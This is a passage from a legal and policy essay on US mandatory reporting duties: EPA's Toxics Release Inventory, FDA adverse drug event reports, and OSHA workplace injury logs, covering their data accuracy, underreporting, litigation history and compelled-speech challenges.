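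In 2021, the investigative newsroom ProPublica checked the figures more directly by asking companies whether they were correct. It had used EPA data to map cancer risk from industrial air pollution, and one of the country's worst spots appeared to be around a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon. The factory had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. EPA assumed that about a fifth of these emissions was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen.

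None of the 39 people a reporter interviewed had heard of any such increase. Oregon's environmental agency, which makes companies show their calculations, had a 2016 figure of about half a pound for hexavalent chromium. The increase appeared because Boeing had begun counting the chromium materials it bought, without subtracting what ended up on its airplanes or in its pollution filters. EPA had noticed the odd figures and asked the factory about them, but apparently dropped the matter when the factory said they were accurate.

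ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29 percent said they had made errors. That is a high rate, but ProPublica chose facilities with alarming figures, which were more likely to be overstated. Companies are also much quicker to correct figures that make them look worse than they are. Figures elsewhere in the inventory may be too low. In 2004, environmental groups estimated that releases of certain carcinogens were four or five times higher than the inventory showed.

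Few facilities measure what leaves their smokestacks. Many estimate it by multiplying their output by a standard factor for the type of process, and EPA has warned that many of these factors should be used only as a last resort. One consultant described the data to ProPublica as "80% math and 20% art". EPA's penalties are almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting the wrong amount, because it is very hard to prove that an estimate was unreasonable.

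A court might call a figure in pounds "purely factual", even though someone at the factory often had to use judgement to produce it. That judgement is about engineering, such as estimating how much solvent evaporated. The factory does not have to decide whether solvent in the air is bad, whereas the social media companies in *X Corp.* had to decide what counts as hate speech.

### Pounds are not risk

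The main criticism of the inventory is that pounds released are a poor measure of harm, a problem that exact figures would not fix. Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, and the harm also depends on where a chemical goes and whether anyone breathes or drinks it. Ammonia and methanol were the chemicals factories released into the air in the largest quantities in 2023, but a few pounds of hexavalent chromium upwind of a school might do more harm than tons of either.

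Total weight can also mislead. About two-thirds of the 3.3 billion pounds of releases reported for 2023 was land disposal, largely by metal mines, which dig up enormous amounts of rock that already contains metals. Waste rock can pollute water, but ranking sites by weight will make a remote mine look worse than a chemical plant in the middle of a city.

The reporting form sometimes hides differences in hazard between chemicals. Companies must report all chromium compounds together, although hexavalent chromium is a known carcinogen and trivalent chromium is not. A handful of facilities told ProPublica that they released no hexavalent chromium but had no way to say so on the form. Their complaint is fair, because their accurate reports lead readers to a false conclusion.

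Defenders reply that the inventory is a place to start looking. Craig Johnston, a law professor and former EPA lawyer, told ProPublica that the data may not be precise but is "a heck of a lot better than nothing". Someone who finds a large figure in the inventory can ask what the chemical is and whether the wind blows toward the houses, which they wouldn't otherwise know to ask.

The government can also supply what the raw figures lack. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* offers a model that compares the potential impact of different releases, taking into account how toxic each chemical is and how many people it might reach. This leaves the company to report the weight and EPA to interpret it. It has the further advantage that EPA can change its mind without asking companies for a different statement. When EPA concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment,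 carried 30 times the cancer risk it had previously thought, a pound on the form was still a pound. (Several facilities did then revise their ethylene oxide reports, and much of the reported problem disappeared.)

This arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on EPA continuing to explain the raw figures. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) describes a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists who was mapping ethylene oxide pollution when people near the plants kept asking how much it raised their risk of cancer. EPA's estimates, published alongside its national air pollution data, answered that question. The resulting maps, from 2023, showed 23 sterilization plants that EPA had linked to elevated risk, and campaigners used the maps to push for tighter limits. After publishing the cancer estimates for more than two decades, EPA left them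 out of its latest update but still released the raw pollution figures. The critics' complaint about raw figures is stronger now that EPA no longer explains them.

### What companies took to court

Industry has sued over the inventory repeatedly, mostly to get a chemical off the list or to shrink what a site must count.

The broadest fight followed EPA's 1994 decision to add 286 chemicals to the inventory. In *Troy Corp. v. Browner* (1997), manufacturers took the "pounds are not risk" argument to court, saying that EPA should have considered how much of each chemical people were likely to encounter before listing it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld nearly all the listings. The Act mentions likely levels outside the site for chemicals that cause short-term illness, but not for those that cause cancer and other lasting harm. The court accepted EPA's view that it could list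 chemicals that cause lasting harm for their toxicity alone.

Industry did better in *American Chemistry Council v. Johnson* (2005), which concerned methyl ethyl ketone, a common solvent. EPA had refused to remove it from the list because it helps form ozone, a component of smog. The same court held that a chemical is not "toxic" under the Act unless exposure to the chemical itself causes the harm, and the solvent came off the list.

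Mining companies disputed what they had to report. In *Barrick Goldstrike Mines v. Whitman* (2003), a gold producer objected to reporting traces of metal that occur naturally in waste rock. A federal trial court ruled that EPA could not categorically deny mines the exemption for very low concentrations.

In the only case to reach the Supreme Court, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), an environmental group sued a Chicago manufacturer that had failed for years to file its forms. The company filed them all before the suit began, and the justices held that the group had no standing because nothing it asked for would remedy the harm the delay had caused it.

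None of these four cases was decided on First Amendment grounds. Someone may have raised a free speech claim in a lesser case, but the companies with the most at stake focused on other arguments. A federal appeals court mentioned the inventory in a 2001 speech case about product labels, but only as an example of a familiar reporting duty. In the solvent case, manufacturers objected to reporting their product as a toxic chemical when they believed it was not one. They could have framed the same objection as a compelled speech claim, but instead they argued successfully that EPA had misread the word "toxic".

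## Drug makers: adverse event reports

Drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when someone falls ill after taking one of their drugs, but they are allowed to deny that the drug was to blame. So they have less reason than the solvent makers to object to what a federal form implies about their products.

FDA needs these reports because the trials companies run before approval miss some dangers. As Lakhan (2026) notes in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*, trials are usually limited in size, length and the kinds of patients they include. A side effect that occurs in one person in 50,000, or takes years of use to appear, will probably be discovered only once the drug is on sale.

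### What a company must report

The main reporting rule for approved drugs is 21 CFR 314.80, which dates from 1985. The current text, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the government's online eCFR, defines an adverse drug experience broadly, as any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes overdoses, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work.

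An adverse event is "serious" if the patient dies, faces immediate danger of death, is hospitalized or has to stay in the hospital longer, suffers a lasting disability, or has a child with a birth defect. Other events can qualify if a doctor judges that the patient might need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.

An event is "unexpected" if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. The company checks the event against the label, so a side effect that its scientists suspected, or that any pharmacologist could have predicted, is still unexpected until the label lists it.

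If an event anywhere in the world is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. The company must then investigate and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it.

Most other events go into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. In these reports, the company must also summarize and analyze the events and list what it has done about them, such as changing the label or starting a study.

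Drug makers must review information about adverse events from any source, including doctors, patients, medical journals and unpublished papers, but only if they obtain or receive it. They don't have to ask hospitals whether any have occurred. Unlike a factory, which must work out its own releases, a drug maker mostly passes on what other people have told it.

### Reporting without deciding the cause

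A single case rarely shows whether a drug caused the harm. If someone with heart disease takes a heart drug and then has a heart attack, the disease alone may explain it. The evidence comes from pooling many cases, an approach a California expert report has also recommended for AI. If companies could wait to report until they were convinced the drug was the cause, each could explain away its cases one by one, and FDA might never see a pattern.

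The rule makes an exception for studies of drugs already on the market, where a company must file a 15-day report only if it concludes there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event. So the duty sometimes depends on the company's opinion about cause, though that opinion is a medical one.

Companies had an obvious reason to dislike the general rule, because a patient's lawyer might treat a report as a confession. Law Journal Newsletters (2013) explains that FDA expected companies to hold back information for fear of prosecution or liability, and wrote a no-admission clause to reassure them. Under the clause, a report does not necessarily reflect a conclusion that the drug caused or contributed to the harm. The company "need not admit, and may deny" that its report amounts to such an admission. (Older writing cites the clause as 314.80(k). It is now paragraph (l), and paragraph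 (k) covers the penalty for failing to report.)

Under the matching rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 803.16, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused the event (FindLaw's copy of the rule, *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute an admission*). Congress enacted a similar clause, reproduced in OpenJurist's *21 USC 379v*, which also covers food, dietary supplements and cosmetics. The federal rules on workplace injury logs contain a similar note.

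The clause separates a fact about a patient from a conclusion about the drug, which readers easily confuse. A company can report that a patient had liver failure six weeks after starting its drug without ever having to state that the drug causes liver failure. FDA was worried about lawsuits, not free speech, but the clause also weakens the objection that the government is making a company say something it does not believe.

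But it gives companies only limited protection in court. It does not keep the report secret or govern whether a judge lets a jury see it.

### One report, from clinic to public record

Suppose a 58-year-old patient starts taking a new blood pressure drug and enters the hospital six weeks later with liver failure. The drug's label lists raised liver enzymes, which can be a sign of mild liver trouble, but nothing worse. On March 2 the patient's doctor, though not required to, telephones the manufacturer.

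The company's safety staff classify the event as serious, because the patient is in the hospital, and as unexpected, because liver failure is more severe than anything on the label. They have until March 17 to report it.

Drug makers fill in an electronic form with the patient's age, gender and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, test results, other medicines and a short account of what happened. They also record whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug. The form identifies the patient by a code but includes the doctor's name and telephone number. If the patient was also taking large doses of acetaminophen, a painkiller that can damage the liver, the company may think the painkiller was the real cause. It can say so, but it must still file the report.

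On March 20 the doctor sends the company a biopsy result. That starts a new 15-day period, which ends on April 4.

FDA adds the report to its public database, where anyone can find a case of liver failure in a 58-year-old who took this drug. The database omits the location, the names of the patient, doctor and hospital, and the account of the illness, which might identify someone. FDA's *Instructions for Requesting Individual Case Reports* tells readers to request a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act and to expect about 15 minutes of processing per case, which they may have to pay for.

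Meanwhile, FDA's reviewers look for similar cases. If they find enough, they may add the drug to a published list, such as *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* for July to September 2025. The agency might eventually add liver failure to the label. Liver failure would then be "expected", and the company would report new cases in its periodic reports instead of within 15 days.

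### Changes to the public database

The FDA's database for drugs, long known as the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, holds reports going back to 1968. For years the agency updated the public version every three months. In August 2025 it began publishing new reports daily, as HealthDay reported in *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025).

On March 11, 2026, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace seven separate databases, in which it had been processing about 6 million reports a year and which cost about $37 million a year to run. The new system first covered reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and FDA planned to add devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May.

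The change affects how FDA publishes reports. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to drug companies, says the launch did not alter the reporting requirements. Visitors must accept a disclaimer before they can search the database, according to Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS*, another law firm's note. On its own page about the system, FDA warns that nobody has verified the reports and that a report does not show that the product caused the event. This warning gives readers a counterpart to the no-admission clause, and it matters more now that they can see a report almost as soon as FDA has processed it.

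### How much goes unreported

Most adverse events never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the adverse reactions found through an intensive search, for example of hospital records, with those that had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not been reported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but in studies of one particular serious reaction to one particular drug, the median was still 85 percent unreported.

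That review is old and covers many countries' systems. Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting*, examined FDA's own database. They estimated how many people took certain drugs and how many known side effects to expect, then compared this with the number of reports. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01 percent to 44 percent, depending on the drug and the side effect. For two groups of drugs that need closer supervision, FDA had received reports of roughly 20 to 33 percent of the minimum expected number of serious events. The method is rough, and for a few side effects it gave figures above 100 percent. But the results suggest that no single correction factor would fix the data.

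Making reporting compulsory for hospitals may not help much. Canada did so for serious events in December 2019. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* (Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 500 patients at a Quebec hospital from before and after the change. It found 302 serious events and no evidence that anyone had reported any of them. After the law took effect, the hospital reported 76 other events across about 32,000 hospitalizations. The study covered one heart and lung hospital during a pandemic, so the result is not a national estimate, but the law did not change much there.

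These studies mostly measure what doctors and patients fail to report, and they do not show that companies hide the reports they receive. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a commentary, does refer to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported, but a handful of incidents can't show how common the practice is.

### Duplicates and missing denominators

Some events appear in the database several times. FDA researchers Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, checked 2,297 reports by hand and classified 901 (39 percent) as duplicates. One event had 21 reports. They took their sample from 12 safety reviews, and the share of duplicates ranged from zero to 94 percent across reviews, so 39 percent isn't a reliable estimate for the whole database.

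The reporting duty itself creates some of these duplicates. When a journal describes a patient who reacted badly to a drug, each company that sells a version of it may send FDA the same case. A doctor may also tell both the company and FDA. The copies are hard to spot because they often differ. The reports agreed on all seven details that the researchers compared, such as age, sex and the suspected drugs, in only 16 percent of the duplicate sets.

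Nor does the database show how many people took each drug, so nobody can use it alone to calculate a rate. Suppose FDA has 200 reports of a reaction to drug A and 50 for drug B. Drug A looks worse. But if 10 million people take A and 500,000 take B, the reported rates are:

A: 200 ÷ 10,000,000 = 2 per 100,000

B: 50 ÷ 500,000 = 10 per 100,000

B now looks five times as dangerous as A. But suppose doctors report only 5 percent of the reactions to A, which is old and familiar, and 50 percent of those to B, which has been in the news. The true rates would then be 40 per 100,000 for A and 20 per 100,000 for B, making A the more dangerous drug.

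The real totals are easy to misread in this way. Lakhan counted 32.8 million reports in the database on the day the new system opened, about 2.9 million of them involving a death. The arthritis drug Humira had the most reports of any product, over 660,000. That partly reflects how many people have taken it and for how long, and does not show that it is the most dangerous. More than a third of all reports omit the patient's age.

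### Dangers the reports revealed

The database is more useful for detecting a danger than for measuring it. In May 2025 FDA warned that people who stop taking the allergy medicines Zyrtec or Xyzal after long use can develop severe itching, sometimes bad enough to keep them in bed. The agency had found 209 cases reported between April 2017 and July 2023.

The details of the 209 cases made them convincing, even though itching is common and the cases were few compared with the more than 62 million packages of these medicines that Americans bought over the counter in 2022 alone. The itching began within five days of stopping the medicine. Of the 93 patients who reported restarting it and then stopping again, 92 began itching again. FDA concluded that the evidence supported a causal link, added a warning to the prescription label and said it would ask manufacturers to add one to the over-the-counter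 packages.

It is less clear how much the companies' legal duty to report contributed. People who took the medicines submitted 182 of the 209 reports, and FDA did not say how many of those came through a manufacturer. In general, though, companies supply most reports. In the sample that Janiczak and colleagues examined, about 95 percent came from manufacturers and 5 percent directly from patients or health workers.

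The system can also be very slow. In January 2025, 28 years after approving the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, FDA added its most prominent kind of warning to the drug because it can cause a life-threatening allergic reaction. Reports and medical journals had described 82 cases since the 1996 approval, including six deaths. The reaction is rare, and its first signs resemble a common, harmless response to the injection.

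### What drug companies have argued about speech

Drug companies have won important First Amendment cases. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on records of which doctors prescribed which drugs. Pharmacies sold these records to data companies, whose customers included drug makers that used them to plan sales visits. The law barred selling the records for marketing, or using them in marketing, without the doctor's consent. The justices ruled six to three that it restricted speech based on content and speaker.

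In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York voted two to one to overturn the conviction of a salesman who had promoted Xyrem, a narcolepsy drug, for uses the FDA had not approved. Doctors may prescribe a drug for such uses, but prosecutors had treated the promotion as evidence of a crime. The court reasoned that the government had in effect prosecuted the salesman for speech.

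In both cases the challengers objected to government restrictions on selling information or promoting a drug. Neither case involved a challenge to the duty to report adverse events. A challenger to that duty could still cite *Sorrell*, because the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, and an adverse event report would be hard to exclude from that description.

Drug companies have also objected to government-required speech, mostly about prices. In 2019 several manufacturers sued over a federal rule requiring television advertisements to state a drug's list price. They raised a First Amendment claim, but the courts struck down the rule because the health department had no authority to issue it. The industry's trade association challenged an Oregon law requiring companies to report on price increases to the state. A trial judge accepted the compelled speech argument in 2024,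 but the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in 2025.

The drug industry has been willing to call a regulatory filing compelled speech, but no company has made that argument against adverse event reports in a prominent case, though one may have tried it in a minor dispute. A challenge would be strongest against the parts that require the company's own views, namely the analysis in the periodic reports and the conclusion about cause in study cases. Most of the duty is forwarding what a doctor said about a patient, which would be much harder to challenge.

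Companies also benefit from adverse event reporting. FDA says in *The FAERS Public Dashboard and its Value to the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2018) that companies use the public data to find reports that never reached them and to compare their drugs with similar products. A company that persuaded a court to end the reporting duty would lose much of its information about problems with competitors' drugs.

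### Permission to sell

A company needs FDA's approval to sell a new drug, and FDA may withdraw that approval if the company fails to keep the required records or file the required reports. By contrast, a factory that fails to file a Toxics Release Inventory form does not lose the right to make solvents. A drug maker could challenge the reporting requirements in court without first violating them, but it would be suing the agency that decides whether it can sell its next product.

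Licensed businesses still have First Amendment rights. California lost *NIFLA* even though the clinics it required to post notices about abortion held state licenses. But the duty to report adverse events is closer to the purpose of the license than those notices were. FDA approves a drug on the evidence available at the time, and the reports help it decide whether that judgement still holds.

The threat of losing approval cannot fully explain the apparent lack of notable free speech challenges, because some companies must report without having an approval to lose. A few prescription drugs are sold without approved applications, and eCFR's *Records and reports concerning adverse drug experiences on marketed prescription drugs* requires their makers to report serious, unexpected events too. A 2006 law requires serious event reports for nonprescription drugs, many of which also lack individual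 approval. Their manufacturers do not appear to have brought a notable free speech challenge either.

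## Employers: workplace injury logs and the lawsuit over publishing them

Most employers, unlike drug makers, need no federal approval to do business, but they must record their workers' serious injuries and illnesses. In 2017 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations sued to stop the government from putting these records online. They argued, among other things, that publication would be compelled speech. No court ruled on that claim, which is the clearest First Amendment challenge to any of the older reporting duties.

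### What goes in the log

Section 8(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep whatever records the Secretary of Labor considers necessary to enforce the Act or learn what causes accidents. The Secretary must also require accurate records of, and periodic reports on, work-related deaths and all but minor injuries and illnesses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, issued the first recordkeeping rules in 1971. The rules now apply to most employers with more than ten employees, though OSHA exempts some less dangerous industries. According to OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016), the rule that led to the lawsuit, the recordkeeping rules covered over 600,000 employers with about 1.3 million workplaces.

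An employer must record a work-related injury or illness if the worker dies, loses consciousness, misses days of work, has to do restricted work or a different job, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. The employer must also record any significant work-related injury or illness that a doctor diagnoses. If a warehouse worker cuts a hand, the employer records the injury if it needs stitches but not if it only needs a bandage, which counts as first aid.

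There are three forms:

- Form 300, the log, has a line for each case. It gives the worker's name and job title, the date and place, a short description of the injury, and the outcome, such as days away from work.
- Form 301, the incident report, describes one case in more detail, including how it happened and who treated the worker.
- Form 300A, the annual summary, gives the workplace's totals for the year without naming anyone. It also gives the average number of employees and the total hours they worked.

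The hours are there so that people can compare workplaces of different sizes. The usual rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours, which is roughly what 100 full-time workers put in over a year. For a plant with 8 recorded cases and 320,000 hours of work:

8 × 200,000 ÷ 320,000 = 5 cases per 100 full-time workers

Most entries are plain facts, but an employer sometimes has to decide whether work caused an injury. A worker who reports a sore back on Monday morning may have hurt it at work or at home. The International Warehouse Logistics Association told OSHA that such doubtful cases are common. Employers have seven days to make an entry and can strike it out or change it if they learn more.

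The regulation opens with a note that recording an injury does not mean "that the employer or employee was at fault", that anyone broke an OSHA rule, or that the worker is entitled to compensation. The note resembles the no-admission clause for drug makers but protects the company slightly less, because employers record only work-related injuries, so an entry does connect the injury to the job.

### Who sees the forms

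For most of the log's history, few people outside the workplace saw it. OSHA inspectors look at the last three years of records at the start of every inspection. Current and former employees and their representatives can ask to see the records but rarely do. OSHA asked recordkeepers about such requests during 2,836 inspections between 1996 and 2011, and 92 percent said no employee had ever made one.

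The annual summary is easier to see because the employer must post it visibly at work from February 1 to April 30. From 1997 to 2012 OSHA also collected summary figures from about 80,000 workplaces a year, and in 2009 it began publishing them under the companies' names. Every employer must also tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about a work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours.

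Employers must also display a government notice about workplace safety law. In *Lake Butler Apparel Co. v. Secretary of Labor* (1975), a clothing company argued that this requirement violated its freedom of speech, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument. The decision offers OSHA only limited help in defending the publication of injury records, because the government wrote the notice, which describes the law and contains no information about the company's safety. The court also decided the case before the Supreme Court had developed either of its tests for commercial speech.

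### The plan to publish

In May 2016 OSHA announced that employers would have to file their injury forms electronically each year. The agency would post most of the information online, leaving out workers' names and other identifying details. Employers did not have to record anything new.

OSHA openly wanted to change how employers behave, and it used the behavioral economics term "nudge" in the heading of its news release (OSHA, 2016). It could inspect only about 1 percent of workplaces a year, so it hoped employers would fix hazards without an inspection if job seekers, investors and customers could look up a company's injury records.

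OSHA has since changed the filing requirement twice, though the duty to keep the forms has stayed the same throughout:

| Rule | Who must file Forms 300 and 301 | Who must file Form 300A |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Workplaces with 250 or more employees | Workplaces with 250 or more employees, and those with 20 to 249 in listed industries |
| 2019 | Nobody | Same as 2016 |
| 2023 | Workplaces with 100 or more employees in listed high-hazard industries | Same as 2016, with an updated list of industries |

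### The compelled speech claim

The groups filed suit in a federal trial court in Oklahoma on January 4, 2017, about two weeks before President Obama left office. The plaintiffs were the National Association of Home Builders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, their Oklahoma counterparts, and three associations of chicken, turkey and egg producers. The case began as *National Association of Home Builders v. Perez* and changed its name with each new Secretary of Labor, becoming *v. Acosta* and finally *v. Su*.

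In its complaint, the National Association of Home Builders and its fellow plaintiffs made seven claims. Three of them concerned publication. The first was that Congress had never authorized OSHA to publish the records, and the second was that OSHA had not justified its decision. The sixth was the First Amendment claim, which takes up only seven short paragraphs. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects a company's choice of what not to say. The groups took this from *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills.
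2. Publication would reveal confidential business information, such as how many people a company employs and how many hours they work.
3. OSHA itself had told a court in 2004 that releasing this kind of information could do companies "substantial competitive injury".
4. The rule therefore forces employers to give confidential information to the public, and it fails whichever First Amendment test applies.

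The groups objected only to making the log public, not to keeping it or showing it to an inspector. Their complaint was about secrecy and would fit more naturally in a trade-secret dispute. They did not say that the forms make employers express an opinion or take sides in a controversy, which is what troubled the judges in *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* *Pacific Gas* is not a close precedent either, because the utility had to distribute someone else's views, whereas an employer reports facts about its own workplace.

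The information was also not very secret. For three months a year, employers already had to post on the wall how many people they employed and how many hours those people worked. OSHA had called these figures confidential in the 2004 case, in which *The New York Times* had asked for injury rates, but the agency lost. The judge found that releasing the rates would not harm companies' competitive position, and OSHA then changed its policy and released the figures on request.

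The poultry associations had made a possibly better argument while OSHA was still considering the rule. They said that injury rates are often a poor measure of a company's safety program, and that OSHA was encouraging people to judge employers on figures without context. Like the solvent makers who did not want to report their product as toxic, they worried about what readers would infer from a true statement. The groups described this objection in the background section of their complaint but did not use it in the First Amendment claim.

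### OSHA's answer

OSHA had already answered a First Amendment objection in the 2016 rule's preamble, the explanation that an agency publishes with a new regulation. The Chamber had argued during the comment period that publication had to pass strict scrutiny and that the rule failed because it was not narrowly tailored. It relied on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a Supreme Court case about campaign finance.

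OSHA replied that *Buckley* concerned political contributions, where disclosure can reveal a person's beliefs and associations, and that disclosure rules face strict scrutiny only in connection with elections. It argued that the Zauderer test applied because the forms contain "purely factual and uncontroversial" information that employers already keep. Under that test, OSHA had to show only that publication was reasonably related to keeping workers safe. It cited *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014) to show that the test applies to more than misleading advertisements. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a requirement that labels show where meat comes from.

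Logan Gowdey, a member of the public, offered OSHA a simpler defense. If a First Amendment claim were realistic, Gowdey wrote, someone would surely have brought it against the Toxics Release Inventory, which involves "far more 'speech'". This is a fair point about how companies and their lawyers had seen such duties until then, but a court hearing the First Amendment argument for the first time would still have to decide it.

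The two sides repeated this exchange when OSHA decided to bring back filing of Forms 300 and 301. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023), which shares its title with the 2016 rule, quotes a Chamber comment that still cites pages from OSHA's 2013 proposal. OSHA's reply repeats most of its 2016 answer word for word and adds that Worksafe, a group that supported the rule, agreed that Zauderer review applied.

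By 2023 that answer was out of date, because OSHA's discussion of the First Amendment does not mention *NIFLA* or *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*, both decided since 2016. *NIFLA* may not pose much of a problem, because an injury log covers the employer's own business and records facts that are not politically controversial, such as a roofer's broken arm. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation* poses a bigger problem. It concerned charities, not elections, so OSHA can no longer assume that only election laws face a demanding test.

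The biggest weakness in OSHA's position is that an injury log, unlike a meat label, is unrelated to a sale. The Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp.* a year after OSHA finished the 2023 rule. A court that followed that decision could agree with OSHA that the log is factual and still review the rule more strictly.

### How the case ended without a ruling

After the change of president in January 2017, supporters of the rule doubted that the government would keep defending it. In March, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked to join the case on behalf of several public health and other organizations. According to Public Citizen's *National Ass'n of Homebuilders v. Acosta*, the judge refused on June 26, finding too little evidence that the government would abandon the rule. Two days later, OSHA gave notice that it planned to reconsider the rule.

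The government then asked the court to pause the case while OSHA worked on a new rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dates the unopposed request to July 10, and the judge granted it the next day, according to Law360's case page, *National Association of Home Builders of the United States v. Perez*. The plaintiffs later gave the date as April 5, which conflicts with the other accounts. OSHA says a Texas suit filed by other industry groups in 2016 also included a First Amendment claim against publication. The court administratively closed that case after OSHA announced its plans.

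OSHA's *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) ended the requirement to file Forms 300 and 301 before OSHA had received any of them. The agency said the detailed records might expose workers' private information and that the benefits of collecting them were uncertain. Free speech was not among the main reasons it gave. A group of states and several public health organizations sued to restore the requirement, but in January 2021 a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that OSHA could drop it.

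On April 1, 2019, the National Association of Home Builders (2019) and the other business groups filed a new complaint that withdrew all their claims about electronic filing, including the First Amendment claim, "in light of" the new rule. They continued to challenge only the parts of the 2016 rule that protect workers who report injuries.

The groups dropped their First Amendment claim, though the 2019 rule did not require them to. Employers still had to file Form 300A, which contains the employee and hours figures that the claim was about. At the time, OSHA was arguing in other lawsuits that the filed forms were confidential, so publication may have seemed unlikely. In 2020 judges in California and Washington, D.C. rejected that argument under the Freedom of Information Act, partly because employers already post the form at work. OSHA put the data online that August, sixteen months after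 the groups dropped their objection.

The rest of the suit lasted another five years. On March 11, 2024, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma granted the government's motion to dismiss in *National Association of Home Builders of the United States v. Su* (2024). The dismissal was without prejudice, so the groups could sue again, and they had 45 days to file another complaint. They apparently did not, because court records listed in Law360's *National Turkey Federation* show a final judgment for the government on May 29.

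That judgment did not settle whether publishing injury records violates the First Amendment, because the groups had withdrawn that claim in 2019. OSHA had just given them much of what they wanted, so the withdrawal does not show that they thought the claim was hopeless. The Chamber raised the argument again in its comments on the 2023 rule, but no prominent lawsuit seems to have followed, even though the rule again provides for publishing individual cases.

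### Does publication make workplaces safer?

The groups also said in their complaint that there was "no evidence" that publishing the records would affect safety. This matters to the First Amendment claim because under Central Hudson review or strict scrutiny, the government would have to show that publication serves its purpose.

In 2016, OSHA had little evidence that publishing injury data would reduce injuries. It had found that after it wrote to employers with high injury rates, injuries serious enough to cause missed workdays fell by 5 percent over three years. But those letters were private, and injury rates often fall after an unusually bad year anyway. For the 2023 rule, the Strategic Organizing Center told OSHA that it had used the published summaries to report on one company's high rate of serious injuries, and that the company had then announced safety improvements. This shows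 that the data can put pressure on an employer, but not whether injuries fell as a result.

The best evidence comes from a different kind of publicity, the press releases that OSHA began issuing in 2009 about employers that had broken safety rules, generally when the penalty was above a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The violations in the two groups were about equally serious, so the press release was the main difference between them. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry complied considerably better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

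Johnson's study is good evidence that publicity can improve safety, but it does not show that publishing injury logs does, because the press releases it examined were about violations. In those press releases, OSHA told local newspapers that it had caught a named company breaking the law and was seeking a large penalty. Readers have to search for injury logs in a database of hundreds of thousands of entries, and OSHA itself says that these entries do not show that anyone did anything wrong. Publishing logs could well have a much smaller effect.

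Several trade associations objected that OSHA could not say a record implies no fault and then publish the record so that people would judge the employer by it. OSHA answered that it does not treat an entry as proof of a violation, but that entries can still point to hazards, and that its inspectors have used them this way since 1972. It also promised to repeat the no-fault note beside the published data. This answer is reasonable for inspectors' use of the records, but less convincing for use by job seekers and customers, because the 2016 plan depended on them preferring companies with fewer recorded injuries.

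### Injuries that never reach the log

Publication could also make the records less accurate. OSHA said in 2016 that employers' records showed over 3 million serious injuries and illnesses a year, and that this was widely recognized to be an undercount, though it did not say by how much.

Employers can keep their injury counts down by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. At a public meeting on the plan in January 2014, many participants warned that publication would give companies another reason to do this, and some said that employers already punished workers who reported injuries. Rewards can have a similar effect. OSHA's examples included prize drawings open only to workers who had not been injured, and bonuses of up to $1,500 if nobody reported a recordable injury. A worker with a sprained wrist might not report it, to avoid costing the team its bonus.

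OSHA therefore added the worker protections that the business groups were still fighting in 2024. Employers must have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries, and OSHA can penalize them for retaliating against a worker even if the worker never files a complaint. The groups argued that "reasonable" was too vague and that Congress had already set a procedure for retaliation cases, which starts with a worker's complaint.

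OSHA also expected publication to make some records more accurate, since careless employers would take more care with forms the public might read. That is plausible, but publication could also make records less accurate, and OSHA had no figures to show which effect would be larger. Without them, a low injury rate in the database could mean that a workplace is safe or that its workers are afraid to report injuries. OSHA allows for this in its 2023 inspection plan, under which it inspects some workplaces with high rates, some with low rates to check that the figures are right, and some that did not file.

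### The rule in 2026

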